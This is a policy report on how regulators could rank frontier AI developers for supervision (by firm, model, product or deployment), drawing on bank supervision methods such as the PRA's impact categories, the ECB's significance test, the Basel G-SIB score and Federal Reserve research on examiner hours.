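# Risk-based supervision of frontier AI developers: firm, model, product or deployment?

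## What is risk-based supervision, and what is its unit?

In risk-based supervision, officials focus their scrutiny on the parts of an industry where harm is most likely and would be most severe. Financial regulators use it to divide their examiners among banks and insurers. Researchers and legislators have begun to propose similar oversight for frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Bank supervisors mostly rank banks, but an AI supervisor could rank the companies, the models they train, the products they make from those models, or the settings in which people use the models. Each is a possible unit of regulation, meaning the thing that a regime ranks, covers or places duties on, and the choice of unit affects which dangers officials notice in time.

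### Information and discretion

Supervision is a form of regulation in which officials can demand non-public information from firms and have discretion over how to act on it. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by the legal scholar Peter Wills, takes both elements from the history of bank oversight. A bank supervisor can read internal risk assessments, observe meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening an investigation. If something looks wrong, the supervisor can offer informal guidance, require a change in business practice, delay a product launch or begin formal enforcement. In a financial crisis, supervisors sometimes relax or tighten capital requirements on their own judgement, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog.

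Officials want both powers because much of what matters about a risky firm is hard to verify from outside. *Bank Supervision*, a research review from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Hirtle and Kovner 2020), distinguishes "hard" information, which outsiders can easily verify, from "soft" information, which takes effort to obtain and judgement to assess. Whether a bank's capital exceeds the legal minimum is hard information, while the quality of its risk management is soft. The same distinction applies to AI developers. An official can check the number of arithmetic operations in a training run (counted in FLOP, for floating-point operations), but has to talk to people to find out whether senior managers would really postpone a release because their own safety staff objected.

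The case for state supervision of banks applies only partly to AI developers. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe a division of labour in which banks manage the frontline risks and the government, having in effect guaranteed the financial system, cannot shed the risk that remains. No government has guaranteed AI developers in that way. But Hirtle and Kovner think the rationale for bank oversight is wider than any guarantee, because owners and managers do not bear the full cost of a bank's failure and so take more risk than is good for everyone else. That reasoning applies fairly easily to AI developers.

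Fixed rules deal well with hard information. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but that they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They would start frontier AI regulation with broad principles and close oversight, and move towards rules later. Banking has already partly made this move. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, recalls that supervisory policy in practice determined how much risk of bank failure to accept in return for more lending, before fixed capital and liquidity rules took over that role. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of a capital ratio, so its supervisors would start as bank supervisors did, using their judgement to decide how much risk to accept.

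Liability applies after harm has occurred. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have let the state's attorney general seek damages from developers who failed to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to be careful, and nobody in government needs to understand how the developer works. But the deterrent is limited by the developer's assets, so a company worth $2 billion has as much to lose from a $2 billion disaster as from a $200 billion one.

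A periodic audit opens the company's files, but on a schedule and against a fixed standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US House in July 2026, would combine an audit with a check closer to supervision. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), independent auditors would check each year whether large developers had followed their own published safety frameworks. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. This organisation would have a supervisor's access and much of a supervisor's discretion, but it would be a private body paid by the developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes keeping government as the main examiner. Under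 that proposal, developers would also file quarterly disclosures on how far they had automated their AI research, and officials could direct accredited private verifiers to carry out extra examinations for cause.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the essay, sets three conditions for using supervision: no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the danger of giving public servants discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills argues that frontier AI meets these conditions because the technology moves too fast for rigid rules and developers know far more about it than governments do. Wills also considers many of the gravest risks still speculative, which makes it unwise either to write heavy rules now or to ignore the risks. Under Wills's scheme, a statute would bar developers from certain activities, such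 as training a model above a compute threshold, unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practice among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about capabilities that developers had not yet made public.

Most of the objections come from experience with banks. Tahyar (2025), a banking lawyer, told a House committee that examiners' work had shifted from quantitative tasks towards judging governance, controls and the quality of management, and that more discretion with less transparency raises doubts about their accountability. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Quarles' Conundrum of Bank Supervision*, Randal Quarles, when he was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described a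 related tension between rulemaking, which is public and general, and supervision, which is confidential and tailored to one institution. Wills accepts that supervisors may act arbitrarily or defer to companies that could pay them far more, and that their access to company secrets makes them a target for hackers.

The hardest part of Wills's test to satisfy is the claim that nothing else would work. Schuett and colleagues are more guarded, and prefer principles and oversight on stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

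### Likelihood times impact

Supervisors rank what they oversee because they cannot examine everything. Hirtle and Kovner report about 3,700 professional supervisory staff at the Federal Reserve alone, and bank supervisors still ration their attention. The shortage affects AI agencies more directly. One proposed US framework would require a government evaluation before each release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that developers could release anyway if the evaluators missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only as far as the evaluators' capacity allowed.

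Ranking by risk requires a way to measure it. The European Union's AI Act (*Article 3*, on the European Commission's website) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. In an invented example, a supervisor with eight examiners oversees four firms. A proper examination takes four examiners a year and halves the chance of a disaster at the firm.

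| Firm | Chance of disaster this year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Expected harm an examination removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1% | $20bn | $200m | $100m |
| X | 2% | $2bn | $40m | $20m |
| Y | 10% | $300m | $30m | $15m |
| Z | 20% | $50m | $10m | $5m |

The supervisor has enough examiners to send full teams to two firms. Sending them to Y and Z, where disaster is most likely, reduces expected harm by $20 million, while sending them to W and X reduces it by $120 million for the same wages. Sending two examiners to each firm reduces it by $70 million if half a team is half as effective, but not at all if half a team is too small to find anything.

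The supervisor uses risk here as a proxy for the harm that scrutiny can prevent. If examining W cut its chance of disaster by a twentieth instead of a half, the examination would remove only $10 million of expected harm, and the examiners would do more good at X and Y. The ranking also depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If W's true chance of disaster is 0.1%, its expected harm drops to $20 million and it falls behind both X and Y. Impact is often easier to estimate than likelihood, which is one reason financial supervisors score the two separately.

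### One model, four units

The same arithmetic would work for models, products or deployments, and following one model through its life shows how these differ.

When a company finishes training a model, it has a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. There is a firm and a model but no product or customer yet. Harm is already possible, because someone could steal the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a foreign adversary could steal an important algorithmic secret and use it to build powerful models of its own.

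In the next stage, internal deployment, the company itself uses the model to write code and help train a successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The danger then depends on both the model and the staff, strategies and other systems around it.

The company then adds software, safeguards and terms of use to the model and sells the package as a product. A model can go into several products, and a product can use more than one model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI Codex and Claude Code as examples of platforms that connect models to a computer to control and automate its functions. Such a coding agent can do things that a chat window built on the same model cannot.

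A deployment is the use of a model in a particular setting, such as a hospital that buys the product and uses it to sort referral letters. If an insurer uses the same product to assess claims, that is a separate deployment, because the same model could harm different people. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defines a "provider" as a party that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system under its own authority.

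Legal definitions of "deploy" vary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as making a model available to a third party, so provisions meant to cover internal use mention it separately.

The units also differ greatly in number. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Deployments number in the millions. Eight examiners could get to know every frontier firm fairly well but would never see most deployments. This is a practical argument for choosing the firm as the unit, though far from the whole case.

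### Trigger, ranking and duties

People who argue about whether to "regulate models" or "regulate companies" are often arguing about three choices at once: the trigger that decides whom a regime applies to, what the supervisor ranks when dividing its attention, and what the duties attach to. A law can use a different unit for each.

Ball and Ramakrishnan separate the trigger that brings a developer under a statute from the duties the developer then has. They prefer a trigger based on the firm, with an illustrative threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. But they also describe a hybrid in which training a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP triggers coverage, and the duties then apply to the developer's risky activities as a whole. Those duties could include guarding against sabotage by employees, which may have nothing to do with the model that triggered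 coverage.

California already has a mixture of this sort in SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its trigger is the model, since the law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a high-compute frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. According to Maldonado, the strictest rules apply only to developers with $500 million or more in revenue, and this threshold crudely ranks firms into two classes. A large developer's safety framework describes how the company manages risk, whereas a transparency report is due for each new or substantially modified model, according to DLA Piper (2025). The term "model-based" therefore fits the law's trigger but only some of its duties.

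Statutory thresholds do little to determine which companies a supervisor should examine first. A revenue threshold can put six companies in the top class without ranking those six. Even under a firm-based statute, one supervisor might rank models and start with the company whose newest model had shown the greatest skill at cyberattacks. Another might rank deployments and start with the company whose products run in the most hospitals.

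### Three invented developers

Three developers, all of them invented, make these choices easier to test. A and B have their headquarters in the supervisor's own country.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | At home | At home | Abroad |
| Revenue last year | $5bn | None | $150m |
| Revenue over 36 months | $9bn | None | $300m |
| AI spending over 36 months | $15bn | $2.5bn | $600m |
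| Compute used to train largest model | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2×10²⁶ FLOP | 5×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Users | 500 million | None | 40 million |

Of the three developers, Developer A is most like a large bank. It has money and customers, and its failure would affect a great many people. Developer B employs 60 people, spent $1.2 billion last year and has one model, which it uses only internally. Developer C has published its model's weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model, and C cannot recall the copies.

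A comes first on every measure in the table. Of the other two, C comes second by revenue or users, and B comes second by training compute or spending. A supervisor with two teams of examiners would send one to A, and would have to decide which of those measures is a better guide to harm before sending the other.

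## How do financial supervisors rank firms by risk?

Bank supervisors make such choices about hundreds or thousands of firms, and most supervisors follow the same steps. They give each firm an impact score by estimating how much harm its failure would do. They judge how likely failure is from the risks in the firm's business and the quality of its controls. Then they combine the two judgements to decide how closely to watch the firm. Supervisors differ in how they combine the judgements and in what they accept as a sign of impact.

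### ARROW

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated most of British finance until 2013, launched an early risk-based framework, the Advanced Risk Responsive Operating Framework (ARROW), in January 2001. In March 2006, the FSA began using a revised version that put more responsibility on the firms themselves (Devine, 2006, *Arrow II*).

The FSA counted something as a risk only if it threatened its legal objectives. The National Audit Office (2007) listed these as market confidence, appropriate consumer protection, less financial crime and better public understanding of the financial system. Losses to a firm's shareholders were not in themselves the FSA's concern, as Louise Pryor points out in an account of the early framework. So a supervisor has to decide what harm it exists to prevent before it can score firms. An AI supervisor whose statute covered only mass casualties would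 rank developers differently from one whose statute also covered fraud.

FSA staff made a single assessment for each firm or group of firms, multiplying the estimated impact of a problem by the probability that it would occur. Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework* reports that the result gave each firm one of four ratings, from low to high, which set the intensity of the FSA's response. In the early version that Pryor describes, a firm in category A could expect a "close and continuous" relationship with its supervisors, and one in category D little or no individual contact. Every firm was subject to the same rules, and its category changed only how much attention it received from the FSA. The FSA aimed to use its resources in the most efficient and economic way, according to its guidance, which the PRA Rulebook still reproduces.

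Multiplying probability by impact loses information, though. A bank with a 1% chance of causing £10 billion of harm and a bank with a 20% chance of causing £500 million both have an expected harm of £100 million. The first needs a large capital buffer and a workable plan for its collapse, while the second probably needs new management soon. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which took over bank supervision from the FSA, keeps the two scores separate.

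### Impact categories and intervention stages

That successor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a part of the Bank of England that has supervised British banks, insurers and major investment firms since April 2013. Under its current method for banks (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023), supervisors start with impact and place each firm in one of four categories (five until 2023). A Category 1 firm could cause very significant disruption to the UK financial system, a Category 2 firm some disruption, a Category 3 firm minor disruption, and a Category 4 firm almost none on its own. Supervisors look at the firm's size, interconnectedness, complexity and type of business, and ask whether other firms could take over its services. They get a provisional category from a numerical score, calculated from data the firm reports, and check it against everything else they know. They repeat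 the exercise every year and tell the firm the result.

The definition of impact covers the harm a firm could do by failing and the harm it could do by operating unsafely. Failure gets most of the attention for banks, but unsafe operation may matter more for AI developers, since a developer could cause a disaster while remaining solvent.

Supervisors next consider what might go wrong. They look at outside conditions, such as the state of the economy or the reliance of many banks on one outsourcing company, and at how the firm makes its money and whether its forecasts are plausible. The PRA calls the combination of these risks and the firm's impact "gross risk". Supervisors then assess the net risk, which is what remains after taking into account the firm's management, risk controls, capital, access to cash, and ability to keep services running through a disruption. Net risk also depends on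 resolvability, meaning how easily the authorities could deal with the firm's failure without disrupting the rest of the system.

Supervisors use most of the same evidence to judge how close the firm is to failure, and place the firm in one of five stages. They leave impact and resolvability out of this judgement because neither affects how close the firm is to failing.

| Stage | Supervisors' judgement | What they may do |
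|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk to the firm's viability | Normal assessment and planning |
| 2 | Moderate risk | Demand extra reports; set a period for fixing weaknesses |
| 3 | Risk to viability unless the firm acts | Require changes to management or the board; limit dividends, bonuses, growth or particular activities |
| 4 | Imminent risk | Set a timetable for recovery, including sales of assets or of the whole firm |
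| 5 | Firm in resolution or winding up | Oversee the process; the compensation scheme may pay depositors |

The PRA sets the intensity of supervision mainly by a firm's impact, closeness to failure and resolvability, and by the PRA's own legal obligations. Supervisors weigh these factors using judgement, without a formula that combines a firm's category and stage into a single number. A Category 1 bank in Stage 1 can therefore expect regular scrutiny even when nothing seems wrong. A tiny lender in Stage 4 will also attract supervisors' attention, although its collapse would barely affect the financial system.

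Firms know their impact category but do not routinely learn their stage. The PRA worries that disclosure could destabilise a firm in times of stress, since depositors who heard that their bank was in Stage 4 might rush to withdraw their money. Supervisors write to most firms individually about the risks that concern them most, but firms in the lowest impact category usually get a standard letter addressed to their whole peer group. The Bank of England announced with its priorities for 2026 that the PRA is moving from a yearly to a two-year supervisory cycle. Two years may suit a mature bank, but a frontier AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

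The PRA does not try to prevent every failure, and its statute explicitly does not require it to. It would rather a badly run bank close in an orderly way than survive on public money. This makes the method more forgiving of error, because a supervisor who misjudges the likelihood of failure can still rely on the plans for winding the bank up.

### The European Central Bank's two steps

The European Central Bank (ECB) separates impact from likelihood more sharply. It directly supervises the banks that meet a legal test of "significance", then scores their condition in a yearly review. National authorities directly supervise the rest. According to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025), 112 banking groups counted as significant from 1 January 2026 and 2,139 institutions as less significant.

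A bank can qualify on any one of these grounds:

| Ground | Test |
|---|---|
| Size | Assets above €30bn |
| National importance | Assets above €5bn and above 20% of the home country's GDP |
| Cross-border activity | Assets above €5bn, subsidiary banks in more than one other participating country, and more than 20% of assets or liabilities across borders |
| National rank | One of the three most significant banks in its country |
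| Public support | Has requested or received direct aid from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund |

The ECB applied the first two thresholds in its latest assessment. The cross-border figures come from the ECB's framework regulation, as reproduced by Better Regulation. Under that regulation, the ECB "may" treat such a group as significant. The last two grounds appear in the same regulation, in the part titled *Determining the status of a supervised entity as significant or less significant*.

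The national test matters only in countries with a GDP below €150 billion, such as Lithuania, because in any larger economy a bank would pass the €30 billion size threshold before its assets reached 20% of GDP. Revolut's European holding company in Lithuania came to qualify under the national test in 2025, because its assets had passed both €5 billion and 20% of the country's GDP. The ECB already supervised the company under a discretionary power to take over responsibility for smaller banks. A bank with the same balance sheet in Germany would not have met the national test, because the test measures a bank's potential impact relative to the size of the national economy.

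Fixed thresholds are easy to check but leave gaps. To fill them, the European Central Bank can take over supervision of a bank that meets none of the criteria if this is necessary to keep supervisory standards consistently high (European Central Bank, 2018).

For banks that pass the test, the yearly review produces a score from 1 to 4. A summary by the consultancy iason describes this score as the supervisor's view of the bank's viability, with higher numbers meaning greater risk. The score therefore serves roughly the same purpose as the PRA's stages, while the significance test has already accounted for impact. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reports that the 2026 review covered 108 banks, with an average score of 2.5, and that 86% of banks kept their 2025 score. The ECB imposed new measures on 78 banks, and the total number of new measures was about half that of the year before. A third of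 the new measures concerned credit risk and about a quarter concerned internal governance, according to Becker (2026), in *EZB*.

Such steady scores could mean that the banks hardly changed, or they could reflect the scorers' habits. *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements* (Oprica and Bobeică, 2026) found that supervisors change the weights of the score's components to account for qualitative information, which smooths out fluctuations in the overall score. This lets supervisors use the qualitative information that makes supervision worthwhile, but it also means that a bank's overall score can stay the same while one of its components gets worse.

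The European Central Bank (ECB) ranks the risks within banks as well as the banks themselves. The ECB (2025) says supervisors need not address every risk at every bank with the same intensity every year. It has given its teams a framework for deciding how much risk to tolerate, and they now follow up findings according to their severity.

### The formula for globally systemic banks

The most mathematical ranking comes from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision. It identifies global systemically important banks, whose failure could disrupt the world economy, by scoring the impact of a bank's failure but not its likelihood.

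The committee collects figures from a sample of the world's largest banks and sorts them into five categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability (how hard it would be to replace the bank's services) and complexity. For each indicator, the bank's own amount is divided by the total for the sample, as the Federal Register (2024) explains. The shares within a category give the category score, and the overall score is the plain average of the five:

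Score = (size + cross-border activity + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity) ÷ 5

Scores are in basis points (hundredths of one per cent), so a bank that accounts for 1.3% of the sample's activity on every indicator scores 130, the cut-off for the list.

Suppose a bank, Bank M, has total exposures (roughly, everything it has lent, invested or promised) of €1,400 billion. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the sample total at the end of 2024 as €112,282 billion. Bank M's share is 1.25%, so it scores 125 for size. The remaining categories work the same way, using real sample totals and invented figures for Bank M.

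| Category | Bank M's figures | Share of sample total (basis points) | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures €1,400bn | 125 | 125 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims €700bn; liabilities €500bn | 264; 230 | 247 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms €180bn; debts to them €200bn; securities issued €310bn | 159; 180; 153 | 164 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody €2,000bn; payments €60,000bn; underwriting €150bn; trading €4,500bn | 88; 174; 165; 91 | 130 |
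| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives €20,000bn; hard-to-value assets €15bn; other trading securities €60bn | 279; 198; 135 | 204 |

Indicators within a category have equal weight, except under substitutability, where custody and payments count for a third each and underwriting and trading share the last third. The five category scores add up to 870, so their average is 174.

The committee sorts scores into buckets 100 points wide. Bank M falls in the lowest, which runs from 130 to 229 and requires extra capital equal to 1% of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). If Bank M has €500 billion of these, its shareholders must provide another €5 billion of loss-absorbing equity. The requirement rises to 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the higher buckets.

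Bank M would have missed the list on size alone, but its foreign business and derivatives put it there. If it doubled its figures for cross-border activity and complexity without growing overall, its score would rise to about 260, after allowing for the increase in the sample totals, and its extra capital would rise to €7.5 billion. A bigger bank that lends almost entirely at home could avoid the list. With exposures of €2,000 billion, it would score 178 for size, but if it scored 30 for cross-border activity, 100 for interconnectedness, 80 for substitutability and 60 for complexity, its overall score would be 90.

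The Financial Stability Board (a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators) publishes the real list each November, and the 2026 list had 29 banks. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that JPMorgan was alone in the 2.5% bucket. BNP Paribas moved up to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to 1%. Changes in the banks' activities explained most of the movement in scores, and complexity had the strongest effect, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). The 3.5% bucket is empty by design, because regulators hope the prospect of landing in it will discourage the largest banks from growing further.

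JPMorgan stays out of the top bucket partly because the committee caps the substitutability score at 500 points, however dominant the bank. The Risk.net analysis *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score* found that this cap had kept JPMorgan's official score below the top threshold for twelve years running. The cap, the equal weights and the cut-off are all matters of judgement, and supervisors can also use their judgement to place a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates. American regulators run a second calculation, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, and impose the higher of the two results.

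Using shares has a subtler weakness. If every bank in the sample doubled its business, every score would stay the same, although the harm from a failure would probably grow. The sample's total exposures rose from €66,313 billion at the end of 2013 to €112,282 billion at the end of 2024. Bank M's €1,400 billion would have given it 211 points for size in 2013, but gives it only 125 now. The formula ranks banks against one another reasonably well, but it cannot show whether banking as a whole has become more dangerous. Ranking AI developers by their share of the industry's computing power would have the same weakness, in an industry that is growing much faster.

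The process is also slow. HSBC's *G-SIB Indicators Disclosure* (2025) gives the bank's figures for 31 December 2024. Regulators used those figures for the 2025 ranking, which sets HSBC's extra capital for 2027.

The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) says that, in addition to higher capital requirements, the listed banks face higher supervisory expectations for risk management, data and internal controls, and that senior regulators review whether each bank could fail in an orderly way.

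### Why size, reach and complexity count as impact

In all of these methods, supervisors use features of the firm that they can observe before a failure, because they cannot directly measure the harm from one that has not happened.

Size is the most obvious criterion. When a large bank fails, many people may be unable to make payments, and small businesses may lose loans they cannot easily replace. A large bank is also harder to close. The British authorities can usually put a small bank through an insolvency process and aim to pay most protected depositors within seven days, but for a large one they may need special legal powers to transfer the business or make creditors absorb the losses. All three current methods use size. The PRA considers it among other features when it assigns firms to categories, the ECB sets a size threshold, and size makes up a fifth of the Basel score.

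Cross-border business makes a bank's failure harder to manage, because authorities in several countries have to act together while each protects its own depositors. The ECB and the Basel Committee measure cross-border business. The PRA does not list it among the main features that determine its impact categories, and deals with it largely through agreements with foreign authorities and joint groups of supervisors for individual banks.

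Supervisors treat complexity in different ways. The PRA counts it towards impact, because it expects the disorderly failure of a large bank with complex legal and operational structures to do systemic damage. But it also considers complexity when judging whether a bank's risk management is good enough, which is a question about likelihood. The Basel Committee counts complexity only towards impact. The ECB's significance test has no threshold for complexity, though related qualities such as interconnectedness can count towards a bank's economic importance.

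All three features indicate what would happen if a bank stopped working. Ranking AI developers by these features would put Developer A at the top and Developer B, which has no customers, near the bottom. B's bankruptcy would affect hardly anyone outside the company. The danger is that B's model, or a thief who stole it, might cause harm while B is still in business.

### Risks spread over many small firms

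Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, two scholars of regulation at the London School of Economics, argued in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010) and *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012) that a regulator that scores firms one by one can neglect risks that build up across many firms it ranks as low-risk. A typical regulator ranks most of its firms this way, so the neglected part of the industry can be very large.

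Suppose a large bank has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would do £10 billion of harm. Its expected harm is £100 million. Suppose also that there are 300 small lenders, each with a 2% chance of failing that year and doing £50 million of harm, which is an expected harm of £1 million each. A list that ranks firms by expected harm would put the bank first, with a hundred times the expected harm of any one lender. But the lenders' combined expected harm is £300 million, three times the bank's.

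Failures do more damage if the lenders have all made the same kind of property loan. If their failures were independent, about six would fail in a typical year and healthy lenders could take on their customers. If they all depend on the same property market, there may be no failures for decades and then 300 at once, with £15 billion of harm and no healthy lenders nearby to help. The expected harm is £300 million a year in both cases, but this simple calculation leaves out the extra damage caused by lenders failing together.

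The PRA cites the "small banks" crisis of the 1990s, in which several firms failed together because of a common exposure. It now says in its definitions of the two lowest impact categories that difficulties across a whole sector could cause disruption, even where each firm alone could cause only minor disruption or almost none. Supervisors compare firms with their peers and examine some risks across a whole group. They also draw on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Under the earlier ARROW framework, the FSA also assessed risks by theme as well as by firm.

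These measures only partly meet the objection. A lender in Category 4 stays there whatever other firms hold, and still gets the standard letter. A review across many firms finds a common weakness only if someone thinks to look for it, and supervisors are least likely to think of it at the firms they know least about. Black and Baldwin discussed other ways to reach low-ranked firms, including random inspections, which need no prior suspicion.

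AI supervision could have the same gap. Developer C has published its model's weights, and if 300 small companies build products on copies of them, a single flaw in the model could appear in all 300 products. A supervisor who ranked those companies one at a time would probably rank them all among the lowest risks.

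## How does a risk ranking decide who gets scrutiny, and does the scrutiny work?

A bank at the top of a supervisor's ranking has a team of officials who work on little else, while a small, healthy bank may go two years between examinations. Economists have studied the time sheets of American examiners to learn how supervisors divide their hours and whether banks that get more hours take less risk. The results are fairly encouraging for small and mid-sized banks, but there is much less evidence on the largest banks, which Developer A most resembles.

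### A team for each firm

The Federal Reserve supervises American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, and assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest and most complex ones (Federal Reserve, *LISCC Program Structure and Governance*). *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes these teams using staff records from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversaw twelve such firms in early 2016, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. In 2014 a team had between 8 and 21 members, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, added about nine people per firm, bringing the average to roughly 20 officials.

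The head of the team deals with the firm's chief executive and board. Other members follow the firm's finances or learn how each division makes its money. The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and can ask for any report or data the firm produces. In meetings, team members ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble.

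If something looks wrong, the team may open an informal inquiry, in which it can hold extra meetings, demand special data or test individual transactions. A formal examination is similar, but it begins with a letter to the bank and a memo on scope and ends with a written report. Teams often prefer informal inquiries because they are quicker. In 2014 the work on these firms took up the time of about 189 people. Routine monitoring and other duties accounted for 113 of them, reviews across several firms for 30, examinations of single firms for 25 and informal inquiries for 21.

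Even a team of 20 supervisors cannot read everything a large bank sends them. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, the teams mostly scan the regular reports for changes and new developments. They leave the bank to find and manage risks, and check whether it does so well. An AI supervisor would probably have to work the same way, reading a developer's own safety tests and repeating only the most important or surprising ones.

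### Where the hours go

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, matched Federal Reserve supervisors' time records from 1998 to 2014 with the size, confidential ratings and later condition of about 770 banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The average bank received about 1,500 hours a year, or roughly three-quarters of one supervisor's time. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets received about three times the average, and smaller banks received about a fifth of it.

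The hours supervisors spent on a bank rose almost in proportion to its assets and steeply with its risk. The Federal Reserve rated banks from 1 (best) to 5, and a bank rated 3 received about 3.7 times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1.

These figures show what supervisors chose to do, which is different from what a bank of a given size needs. To separate the two, the economists modelled the hours needed to supervise a bank as

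Hours = e^s × A^α

where s is the intensity of supervision, A is the bank's assets and α measures how quickly the work grows with size. If α were 1, a bank twice as big would need twice the hours. They put α at about 0.6, so a bank that is 10% larger needs only about 6% more hours for the same result.

Suppose a bank with $10 billion in assets needs 1,000 hours of examiners' time a year. With α at 0.6, a bank with $100 billion needs about 4,000 hours, because 10^0.6 is roughly 4. Ten $10 billion banks would need 10,000 hours, so breaking up the large bank would multiply the examiners' work by two and a half, which people who want to split up big banks seldom consider. The estimate of α ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, depending on the measure of bank distress, and part of the difference in hours may arise because large banks are inherently safer. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI developers.

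Despite this saving, supervisors gave large banks hours in proportion to their size, because they cared disproportionately about distress at large banks, which can spread to the rest of the economy. This preference grew stronger after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff increased by about half, but hours at large banks rose by about 90%, while hours at banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by more than 20%, after allowing for size and risk. The economists estimate that risk fell at the large banks and rose by more at the small ones, so the average bank became more likely to get into trouble.

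This is the neglect Black and Baldwin warned of, though it may still have been the right choice. The failure of one giant bank can do more harm than the failure of many small lenders, and an average that counts every bank equally ignores that difference. But the shift hurt small banks, and they lose supervision again whenever times are hard. Eisenbach (2016) found that when distress somewhere demands more attention, supervisors take hours from small banks but not from large ones.

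Risky banks received far more supervisory hours than safe ones, but Eisenbach and colleagues calculated from the same data that this was still too few to minimise distress across all banks. Supervisors' preference for safe banks weakened their response to risk by about 30%. Supervisors may have overestimated the small chance that a safe bank would fail, or underestimated the larger chance that a risky one would.

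### Do closely watched banks take less risk?

Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would make supervision look useless or even harmful, because supervisors spend the most time at the banks most likely to fail. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need to find banks that received more attention for some reason unrelated to their condition.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the Federal Reserve's district boundaries to study the effect of supervision. The Federal Reserve has supervised banks through twelve regional districts since 1913, and the boundaries have stayed the same while the banking industry has moved. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion in assets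 can therefore be among the largest in one district but not in another. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, roughly the top five, and spend at least twice as many hours on them as their size, complexity and ratings would predict.

The economists matched each of these top banks with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The top banks had a share of loans in serious arrears that was about a quarter lower, and their earnings were steadier, with a standard deviation 60% as large. The gap widened in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The top banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in earnings volatility.

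The design is clever but has clear limits. It excludes the very largest banks, because no similar bank ranks low in another district, and the biggest bank in the matched group had assets of just under $100 billion. Bank failures were too rare to study directly. The economists could not tell which of the supervisors' activities made the difference, or rule out that banks at the top of a district face weaker competition. The finding that the added safety cost the banks nothing is also less secure than the finding that it lowered risk. Hirtle and colleagues reported in an earlier summary of the work that lower risk in the banks' shares came with correspondingly lower returns, but this trade-off no longer appeared in the 2019 revision.

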